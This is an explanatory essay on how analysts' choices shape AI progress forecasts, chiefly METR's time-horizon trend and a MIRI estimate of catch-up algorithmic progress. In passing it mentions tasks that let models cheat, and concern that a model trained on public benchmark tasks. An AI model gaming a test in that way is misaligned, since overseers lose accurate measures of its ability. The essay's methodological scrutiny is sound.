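# Analyst choices in AI forecasting: how they compound and whether they cancel out

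## How a forecast of AI progress is built, and where the analyst decides

A forecast of AI progress estimates when AI will reach some level of ability, such as being able to do a month of a software engineer's work without help. Most forecasts fit a trend to measurements of past models and extend it forward. The result also depends on how the analyst decides what to measure, which models to include, where to start the trend and how to treat outliers, and two careful analysts can decide differently.

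An analyst's choice of which years to extrapolate from can move a forecast by about two years, even when the dataset is the same. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and then tested AI models on the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used the results to estimate when a model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person one working month (167 hours). The trend from 2019 to 2025 gave a central date of mid-2029, while the trend from 2024 and 2025 alone gave 2027, perhaps even late 2026.

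Both dates come from the same measurements. The shorter trend may better reflect how companies train models now, since developers had begun to train them specifically for long chains of actions. But it contains only seven frontier models (models at or near the best performance of their date), fewer than the longer trend, so Kwa and colleagues put little confidence in it. They made the longer trend their main result, though an analyst could also have argued for the shorter one.

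### What counts as an analyst's choice

The term for such decisions, "researcher degrees of freedom", comes from psychology. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used it for the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. One ordinary example in the paper is how to treat outliers, data points far from the rest. Roughly 30 articles that used reaction times had different cut-offs for discarding responses as "too fast", including 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so researchers can justify any of them.

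To show the damage analysts' choices can do, Simmons and colleagues had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. They reported a statistically significant result: the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth. The participants were real and each statistical method was legitimate. They then simulated experiments with no real effect, using a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time. Allowing the analyst any one of four common freedoms raised that rate to between 8% and 13%, and allowing all four raised it to 61%.

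In forecasting, a researcher degree of freedom is a point in the analysis where several options are defensible and the analyst must pick one. A complete set of picks is a specification, and each specification yields one estimate. Ten such points with two options each make 1,024 specifications. Forecasters are usually not testing for an effect, so the typical harm is a date that an equally competent analyst would have put years earlier or later, rather than a false positive.

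All of this can happen without bad intent, and even when the analyst runs only one analysis. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a researcher who runs one analysis but would have run a different, equally reasonable one if the data had looked different. Gelman and Loken disliked the word "fishing" for this and had doubts about "researcher degrees of freedom", because both suggest someone trying one analysis after another. Researchers who know they didn't do that then conclude that the problem doesn't apply to them.

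METR made a seemingly harmless choice of this kind in its own work. In exploratory work, the team measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 and found a doubling time (how long a growing quantity takes to double) of about six months, or about three months with the 2024 models alone. The error bars were very wide, so the team wrote a set of very short tasks on which it could also measure models from 2019 onward, and the headline doubling time became about seven months. Adding these tasks was a sensible response to thin data, but the decision also depended on how the data happened to look, and the team might never have made it if the early result had been steadier.

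Sampling error is one of three sources of error that are easy to confuse with analyst choice. It arises because the data are a limited sample, and more data reduce it. But adding tasks to METR's suite would not settle whether the trend should start in 2019 or 2024. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) separates sampling error from analyst choice by contrasting the p-value, which concerns how one fixed analysis would behave on new samples, with an "m-value", the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would support a claim at least as extreme.

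A mistake differs from an analyst's choice because nobody defends it once someone spots it. Until March 2026, METR's software included a regularization penalty that flattened the curve it fitted to each model. This inflated the results of the strongest models, and when METR removed the penalty, recent estimates fell by up to 20%. METR called it a modelling mistake. But what counts as a mistake can change. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had treated the strength of the same penalty as a methodological choice and varied it in their robustness checks.

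Finally, no analysis of past data can remove all uncertainty about the future. The trend may change if companies run short of computing power or if AI starts to speed up AI research. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to such changes and to doubts about whether their tasks resemble real work.

### METR's method, step by step

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, and it usually finishes them much faster.

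The work starts with choosing tasks. The 2025 suite combined 97 varied software tasks of one minute to 30 hours, seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each, 66 single-step tasks of one to 30 seconds, and a few others. One of the shortest is to pick out the shell script from four file names, and one of the long ones is to make a financial backtesting program run 30 times faster. The team had to decide what kind of work to represent, and chose self-contained tasks that a computer can grade. It also had to decide how much near-duplicates should count, and gave each task from a family of *n* similar tasks a weight of 1/√*n*, so a large family counts for more than a small one but not in proportion to its size.

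The next step is to measure how long people take to do the tasks. METR used more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours, though for 21 tasks it estimated the time instead. The analyst has to choose whose time to use and how to treat failed attempts. On a handful of real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR dropped failed attempts because people often gave up for reasons that had little to do with difficulty, including a payment scheme that rewarded moving on. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), took the failures into account, time horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

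The analyst also has to combine the times of successful attempts on the same task. METR used the geometric mean, which for times of one hour and four hours is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. In METR (2026), a researcher who had co-written the 2025 paper estimated that switching to the ordinary average would make times about 25% longer, and described such conventions as judgement calls about which consistency mattered most. The timing data is weakest for long tasks. The revised suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of them.

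Then the AI models attempt each task about eight times, inside a program that lets them run commands and read the results. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task is scored on a scale, someone must set the pass mark. For the eight-hour research tasks, METR set it at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

For each AI model, METR now fits a curve that relates the chance of success to human time:

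$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula multiplies *β* by the gap between *h* and *t* on a logarithmic scale, then uses an S-shaped function to convert the result into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the gap is zero and *p* is one half. With natural logarithms and *β* = 1, the formula reduces to *h*/(*h* + *t*), so a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of three-hour tasks and 75% of twenty-minute ones. The software searches for the *h* and *β* that best match the observed passes and fails.

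The analyst chooses the S-shaped curve and assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, an assumption that *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) relaxes. The analyst also chooses the 50% success threshold. Raising it to 80% makes the horizons four to six times shorter but barely changes the doubling time, which is then 204 days.

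The last step turns a set of horizons into a trend, and it depends on the logarithmic scale. On such a scale equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from one minute to two is as long as the step from one hour to two. Growth by a constant factor per year, which bends ever more steeply upward on an ordinary chart, becomes a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and o3, from 2025, about 110 minutes. That is a factor of 3,300, or between eleven and twelve doublings in about six years. METR fits a straight line through all the frontier models by linear regression, which minimises the squared vertical distances between the points and the line:

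$$\log h = a + b \times \text{release date}, \qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\log 2}{b}$$

The logarithm of the horizon equals a starting level *a* plus a slope *b* times the date. A steeper slope means a shorter doubling time. The analyst has decided which models to include, when the fitting window (the span of dates used to fit the trend) starts, that the line is straight, and that each model is dated by its public release rather than its training.

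The headline result of 2025 was a doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues wrote that the method involved "many somewhat arbitrary choices". They reran it with a number of those choices altered and found the results largely robust. METR has since changed the tasks and re-estimated the models, so the 2025 result is no longer current. METR's newest evidence is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

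### What the interval covers

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, if its assumptions hold. METR cannot repeat the project thousands of times with new tasks, so it uses the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing from the old one. Each round picks task families at random, allowing repeats, so some appear more than once and others drop out. It then does the same with tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and recalculates the doubling time. The middle 95% of the doubling times from 10,000 rounds gives a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

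For a single model, the same procedure can give a very wide range. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of eleven. The slope of the trend is much less uncertain, because a sample of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon together, which mostly shifts the line up without changing its slope.

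But all 10,000 rounds use the same specification. They draw only from the tasks METR selected, which leaves out other kinds such as visual computer use, where METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. They keep the same models, start date, S-curve and straight line. They also treat each human time as exact, though METR estimates that a single person's time can easily be off by a factor of three.

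Uncertainty in the human times doesn't matter very much for the trend. When ErnestScribbler added it, the intervals around individual horizons widened by 14%, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. METR's own review of alternative curves likewise found that reasonable ones mostly stay inside the intervals for individual models, but those intervals are so wide that this is fairly weak reassurance. The interval for the trend is narrower, so a different choice can more easily move the estimate outside it. With only the 2024 models, the 2025 tasks give a doubling time of 143 days, well outside the trend's interval of 166 to 240 days.

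### Models with several inputs, and surveys

Other forecasters build the date from several quantities instead of extending one trend line. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then when somebody could afford it. To estimate the date, she multiplied projected spending by the computation a dollar buys, and adjusted for algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given performance. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, combines time horizons with assumptions about how far AI will speed up AI research. In the group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew on a METR estimate that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as its historical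 rate, and all of them now expect an AI that outclasses human AI researchers in 2027. Each input requires its own choices, and some of these can change the forecast a lot. According to METR, one setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which governs how much easier each further doubling of the time horizon becomes, could by itself move the arrival of an automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

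In a survey, experts do the extrapolation, and the analyst chooses how to define the milestone and word the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review also reports that the framing of the question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

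## Which models and tasks are counted, and how outliers are treated

Before fitting a trend, a forecaster decides which AI models to include, which tasks to score them on, and how to treat outliers. These decisions sometimes barely matter, but they can change the answer severalfold. One analyst estimated that AI training gets cheaper by a factor of either 16 or 57 per year, using the same data but giving different weight to the extreme results.

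### Which models go in

METR builds its trend from models that were the best available when they were released, which were 17 of the 33 it had measured on its original tasks. This choice suits the question of when the best AI will manage a month-long project. An analyst asking what a typical company's AI can do would also include smaller and cheaper models, which would lower the time horizons and might change the slope.

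Whether a model counts as a record-setter also depends on which others METR has tested. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the list lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and the oldest, such as GPT-2, would have needed large changes to the program that runs them. METR skipped the rest because they were too far from the frontier to affect its trend. That's reasonable, but the new scores can't show what a trend through all the models would look like.

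The same model can also be counted more than once. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew a METR graph of Anthropic's models using only the public ones, then only the Opus line, then everything except the smaller Sonnet models. Two unnamed models on the graph had the same dates as public ones, and dprkay thought they were other versions of the same underlying models. If so, a trend that counts every version gives some training runs double weight. dprkay also thought the points fitted a one-time jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

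*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) projected METR's data to 2030 using only the 10 of 32 models with "gpt" in their names. This odd rule excludes OpenAI's o3 and includes gpt-oss-120b, which never set a record, but it barely changed the result. The doubling time for the length of tasks completed with 80% probability was about 7 months, compared with 6.8 months (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 7.8) for all 32 models. The ten models cover the same period as the full set, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and the points at the two ends of a period have the most influence on the slope.

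### Leverage and leave-one-out checks

Statisticians call a point's capacity to pull on a fitted line its leverage. For a straight line through *n* points with dates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and average date $\bar{x}$, the leverage of point *i* is

$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2}$$

A point's leverage depends only on how far its date is from the average date. A point with high leverage distorts the slope only if its value is also off the line.

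Suppose five models come out a year apart, and the computation needed to train them falls by a factor of 3.2 each year. The first and last models each have a leverage of 0.6, and the middle one has 0.2. If someone records the last model's computation as ten times too low, the fitted yearly decline rises from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 5. The same mistake on the middle model lowers the whole line a little but leaves the yearly decline at a factor of 3.2.

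A leave-one-out check tests for this kind of dependence by removing each point in turn and refitting the line. In the example with the faulty last model, the five refits give rates from 3.2 to 6.3. That wide range is a warning, and the refit without the last model indicates which point to examine. The check can miss two faulty points that are close together, since removing either leaves the other in place. It also cannot reveal an error that all the recent models share.

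### Catch-up algorithmic progress: 3, 16 or 57 times a year

The figures of 16 and 57 come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by an analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The analyst presented it as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. The paper estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing AI model falls after that model is built. This "catch-up" progress differs from the contribution of better algorithms to the best models of the day, and it may well be faster, because latecomers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the stronger model's output.

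The analyst combined estimates of training computation from the research group Epoch AI with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses score thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and so on. At each threshold the analyst kept only the models that had reached it with less computation than any model before them, and fitted a line through those:

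$$\log_{10} C = a - s \times \text{years}, \qquad \text{yearly reduction} = 10^{s}$$

Here *C* is the training computation and *s* is the slope. A slope of 1 means the computation needed falls tenfold each year, and a slope of 2 means it falls a hundredfold.

The results range from a factor of 2 per year to a factor of about 30,000. The table also gives the analyst's leave-one-out ranges, converted here from slopes into yearly factors. Removing one model can make another a record-setter, so the analyst recalculated the set of record-setters after each removal.

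| Score threshold | Models on the line | Yearly reduction | Range with one model removed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 9× to 22× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11× | 8× to 13× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9× | 8× to 33× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 50× to 318× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 14× to 26× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 21× to 9,500× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 17× | 9× to 17,000× | 8 |
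| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 3,300× to 208,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2× | none | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11× | none | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 6× | none | 0 |

To get a single figure, the analyst gave each threshold a subjective weight and averaged the slopes:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k} = 1.76, \qquad 10^{1.76} \approx 57$$

Averaging slopes means averaging on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extreme values. An ordinary weighted average of the yearly reductions would be about 3,600, nearly all of it from the threshold of 45. That threshold still has a lot of influence on the logarithmic scale. Leaving it out and keeping the other weights lowers the average from 57 to about 25, and weighting all twelve thresholds equally gives 30. The median, which doesn't depend on how extreme the outliers are, is 16.

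As a sanity check, the analyst compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about an eleventh of the computation and scored higher. That implies an efficiency gain of roughly 47 times a year, closer to the mean than to the median. But the analyst chose the pair partly because both models were near the frontier of efficiency when they came out, so the comparison is weak evidence about the typical rate.

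The usual reference point is much lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every 8.4 months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to factors of 6.3 to 1.8 a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists other estimates near 3. Part of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things, so both could be right. The 2024 paper used data up to 2023 and covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's scores also reflect gains from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

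Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried almost the same method as MIRI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their estimates ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of around 10, and they put the method in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. Their preferred method had its own selection problem, because it used just 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families, to estimate how ability rises with computation. They also excluded models trained on the output of stronger ones. MIRI's analyst saw no good reason to do that when studying catch-up, since copying from stronger models is one way developers catch up.

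Some of the spread across thresholds is expected. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that early models can reach an easy threshold with a bit more computation, which makes better algorithms look less important. At a hard threshold, an early model might have needed an enormous amount of computation, so better algorithms appear to account for almost all the progress. This effect can't explain all of the spread in MIRI's table, though, where a threshold of 40 gives 17 times a year and a threshold of 45 gives 30,000 times.

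### What happens when the filter changes

The main analysis used only models whose computation estimates Epoch AI had rated "confident" or "likely". Using only the confident estimates gives a weighted mean of 47 and a median of 13. Including every model with any estimate gives 55 and 70. The looser filter therefore changes the weighted mean little but more than quadruples the median, even though the median is usually the more robust statistic.

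The extra models, among them xAI's Grok 4, produce absurdly steep slopes at the thresholds from 50 to 65. At 50 the rate is 2.65 × 10¹⁶ times a year, because the line covers only nine weeks and a fitted fall of about 700-fold over that period is extended to a full year. The weighted mean is unaffected because the analyst had given those thresholds a weight of zero. The median counts every threshold equally, so the four enormous values raise it.

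### The dispute over Grok 3 and Llama

A critic of the analysis argued that its result depended heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely believed to have used vast amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. When such a model is the first to reach a threshold, the trend line starts at too high a level of computation, and the next competent model makes progress look faster than it was. Grok 3 was the first to reach the threshold of 45, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with far less computation, an implausibly large improvement in algorithms for one week. The critic wanted separate estimates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

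The analyst answered with the leave-one-out results. Llama 3.1-405B wasn't the most influential model on the one line where it appeared. Without Grok 3, the rate at 45 was still above 3,000 times a year. Removing both models from the whole analysis lowered the weighted mean from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16.

The critic conceded that the original claim was wrong, but still thought a drop from 57 to 44 was large for two models to cause, and that it was probably due to Grok 3 alone. The critic also preferred the median, and objected more broadly that a method is unreliable, whichever models it includes, when its results vary so widely and depend so heavily on choices that shouldn't matter much. The rerun couldn't resolve that objection. Some likely biases also affect recent models as a group. Developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and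 reasoning models use more computation when they answer, which the training figures don't include.

Still, the critic and the analyst ended up fairly close. The critic agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up progress. The analyst's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic predicted that the computation needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, would fall about 13-fold over the following year, and the analyst predicted about 20-fold. The critic's argument about method was persuasive, but the analyst had already conceded much of it by giving such a wide interval. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of this kind by close to tenfold.

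The exchange also showed that an inclusion rule can create an outlier. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first, and plausibly with less computation. The analyst had no good estimate of o1's computation, so left it out. With o1 in the data, Grok 3 might not have been on the line, and the slope at 45 would have been gentler. The analysis leaves out companies that keep their training details secret, and those companies build many of the best models.

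### Which tasks go in

METR keeps most of its tasks private because a company could train its models on public ones, deliberately or not. In the revised suite, 34 of the 228 tasks are public. In March 2026 METR recalculated its horizons from the private tasks alone, and most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

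Almost all of that came from the suite's five long machine-learning research tasks, all of which are public. One task was to train a small chatbot by reinforcement learning. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had failed it every time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The tasks are also optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at in general. METR concluded that the scores seemed legitimate and that the episode mostly showed how much a few tasks can matter.

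Dismissing a model's failures on short tasks as flukes can lower its estimated time horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the estimated 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there count heavily against a steep curve. Fitting those failures makes the curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

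In December 2025, the essay *How to game the METR plot* argued that METR's suite had too few tasks in the range that mattered. The leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and only 14 of the tasks were of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long and none of those between two and four. By the essay's count, the longer group had only six tasks. Most were cybersecurity contests, and Anthropic may have avoided training on cybersecurity because of its dangers. If so, the model's 59-minute horizon partly reflected METR's choice of topics.

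In the discussion that followed, a METR employee fitted a deliberately silly alternative curve and still found exponential growth. Another reader argued that 14 tasks can't overturn the trend, because it rests on six years of data and similar trends in other datasets. That argument defends the long-run trend well, but it gives little support to the recent slope or the ranking of individual models. One of the researchers behind METR's 2025 paper agreed that the number and range of tasks was one of the main reasons people misread time horizons.

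The shortage of tasks has since shifted to longer ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra counted 19 tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time. It had never solved the other five, but these were too few to show much about how far its abilities extended.

Changing the task suite can alter the trend's slope as well as its level. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. With lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The two calculations used slightly different sets of models, so the task changes may not explain all of the difference. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it attributed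 to having no rigid rule for choosing them.

An analyst might prefer to keep only tasks that people have completed under timed conditions. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR uses an expert's estimate of the completion time for 29% of its tasks, because no valid timings exist. Those include 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so keeping only timed tasks would discard most of the evidence about the strongest models. MIRI's analysis lost evidence in a similar way when it excluded o1 for lack of a reliable computation estimate.

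METR's latest update, in November 2026, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that exponential growth continues on tasks where a computer can check the answer. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. A forecaster who excludes such tasks gets a clearer trend, but only for the part of AI research that is easiest to check.

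### Correcting an error or removing the signal

Early versions of MIRI's analysis gave about 200 times a year. The analyst checked the models that moved the lines most and found that Epoch AI's database had wrong computation figures for two of them, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. It was right to correct these figures because they were wrong regardless of where they fell on the chart. The same goes for METR's removal of tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways for a model to cheat.

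Even so, checking only the outliers for errors is lopsided, because a wrong figure near the trend line goes unnoticed. Random errors also don't average out, because MIRI's method keeps only the cheapest model so far. An estimate that is too low can therefore set the trend, while one that is too high usually drops out. It is safer to check every model that could reach the line, by the same standard, before seeing how the corrections change the slope.

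Grok 3 is harder to decide on, because nobody showed that its figure was wrong. It belongs in an estimate of how quickly rivals match the first model to reach a given capability while using fewer resources. If the question is how fast the most efficient methods improve, including it mostly adds one company's unusually heavy use of resources. Opus 4.6's results on the research tasks are also real, and dropping them would hide a strength, but it would be just as wrong to assume that the strength extends to all twelve-hour work.

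Forecasters have to be most careful with the newest point because it has high leverage at the end of the trend line and would be the first evidence of any recent speedup. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Dropping every model above 16 hours would exclude the most capable models and make growth look slower than it was. An analyst can instead record such a model as "at least 16 hours" and fit the trend with a method that accepts lower bounds, which keeps the evidence of rapid growth without relying on the exact figure.

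## How far back the trend is fitted

In METR's revised data, time horizons double about every 196 days (3.6 times growth a year) if the trend starts in 2019, and about every 89 days (17 times growth a year) if it starts in 2024. The shorter window better reflects how developers build models now, but it contains so few models that many different slopes can fit them.

### What a shorter window costs

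The standard error of a slope is a measure of how much it would typically vary if one could draw fresh data from the same trend. For a straight line it is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(b) \approx \frac{s}{s_x\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *s* is the residual spread (the typical vertical distance between the points and the line), $s_x$ is the standard deviation of the dates and *n* is the number of models. If the models are spread evenly over the window, halving its length halves $s_x$, which doubles the slope's error. It also halves *n*, which multiplies the error by another √2, so the slope becomes about 2.8 times as uncertain.

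Suppose developers release two frontier models a year, time horizons double every 207 days, and a typical model lies a factor of 1.5 above or below the trend. Doubling times within two standard errors of the true slope then range from 186 to 234 days with six years of data, from 157 to 305 days with three years, and from 109 days to more than six years with 18 months (three models). The real uncertainty may be larger, because this calculation assumes that models deviate from the trend independently.

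A long window has the opposite weakness of responding slowly when growth changes. If models are spread evenly across the window and growth speeds up in its last quarter, the fitted slope gives the new rate only 16% of the weight and the old rate the rest. A rise from two doublings a year to four would produce a fitted rate of 2.3. The newest models have high leverage, but too few of them lie above the old line to raise the slope much.

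The better window depends on how much the growth rate has changed. In the example with two models a year, the 18-month window estimates the current rate more accurately (by average squared error) only if growth has changed by almost one doubling a year, which for a speedup means the doubling time has fallen from 207 days to about 135. For smaller speedups, the six-year line gets the current rate wrong, but on average it is still closer than a line through three models.

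### METR's competing windows

The speedup in METR's data is large enough that how far back to fit the trend is a close call. The 2025 estimate of a 207-day doubling time used 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025, while the 2024 models alone gave 143 days. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* noted that the faster trend rested on only six data points. Kwa and colleagues also found evidence of a speedup. OpenAI's o3 lay above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, though the p-value would be about 0.07 if they had picked o3 for being the most unusual of the 12 models. When they extended the 2023–2025 trend backward, without the very short tasks, it agreed with the trend since 2019.

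*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. METR had estimated 143 days for the 2024 models, so two estimates for the same year differed by six weeks, which isn't surprising with so few models.

In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three windows, on both its old and its revised tasks:

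| Start of window | Old tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revised trend that starts in 2019 still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The revised suite has 11 record-setting models, all from 2023 or later. At least two of them are versions of GPT-4 from 2023, so at most nine fall in the window that starts in 2024.

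The long-run rate falls outside the interval of 107 to 161 days, but this is weaker evidence against that rate than it seems. METR's bootstrap keeps the same models, so the interval doesn't show how the slope might have differed if companies had released a different handful.

The start date of the fitted trend affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks or uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. On the revised tasks, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by 55%. Revising the tasks cut the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, and uncertainty in the human times changed doubling times by less than 10% in every variant that ErnestScribbler tried.

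The results from early 2026 favoured the shorter windows. Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the best measured time horizon was about five hours when she made her forecasts, and that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She forecast 24 hours, and within about a month she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. Over the 13 months from Claude Opus 4.5's release to the end of 2026, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 20 hours on the revised trend from 2019, 40 hours on the trend from 2023 and 110 hours on the trend from 2024. By early May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview in the range above 16 hours, the 2019 trend would have reached only nine hours and the 2024 trend 18. Mythos Preview is only one model, and METR considers its measurements in that range unreliable, but the result is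 hard to reconcile with the long-run trend.

Mythos Preview was still the latest addition to METR's results page in August 2026. Kinniment and colleagues continued the measurements in November with longer tasks. An analyst who combines the old and new results has to avoid mistaking the change of tasks for a change in growth.

Part of the apparent speedup may also come from the task-length scale itself. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025, inside both of METR's shorter windows. But growth stayed fast afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour in February 2025, and nine months later Opus 4.5 had one of 5 hours 20 minutes, a doubling every 113 days. This is only a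 rough check because it uses just two models.

### A jump or a new rate

Even a real speedup may not last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers had used much less computation for it than for pretraining, but were rapidly closing the gap. After that, growth could return to the old rate, and the speedup would have moved the trend forward by less than a year.

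That would be a level shift, which multiplies all later values by one factor, rather than a slope change, which alters the growth rate. The two are easy to confuse in a short window. If time horizons normally double twice a year and a new method adds two extra doublings over 18 months, a trend fitted to those 18 months will include five doublings, or 3.3 a year. Extending that trend assumes the one-time gain will repeat every 18 months. An analyst who believes in a level shift should start from the newest models' level but use the growth rate from the long window. Fast growth into the spring of 2026 counts against a brief catch-up, but a longer one is still possible.

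### Training compute, and separating the window from the models

Forecasters have relied on a short, steep trend before. *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018), an OpenAI analysis, estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) used data on 123 notable systems and found a doubling about every six months since 2010. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that computation had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies computation by about 200,000, while doubling every six months multiplies it by about 1,000.

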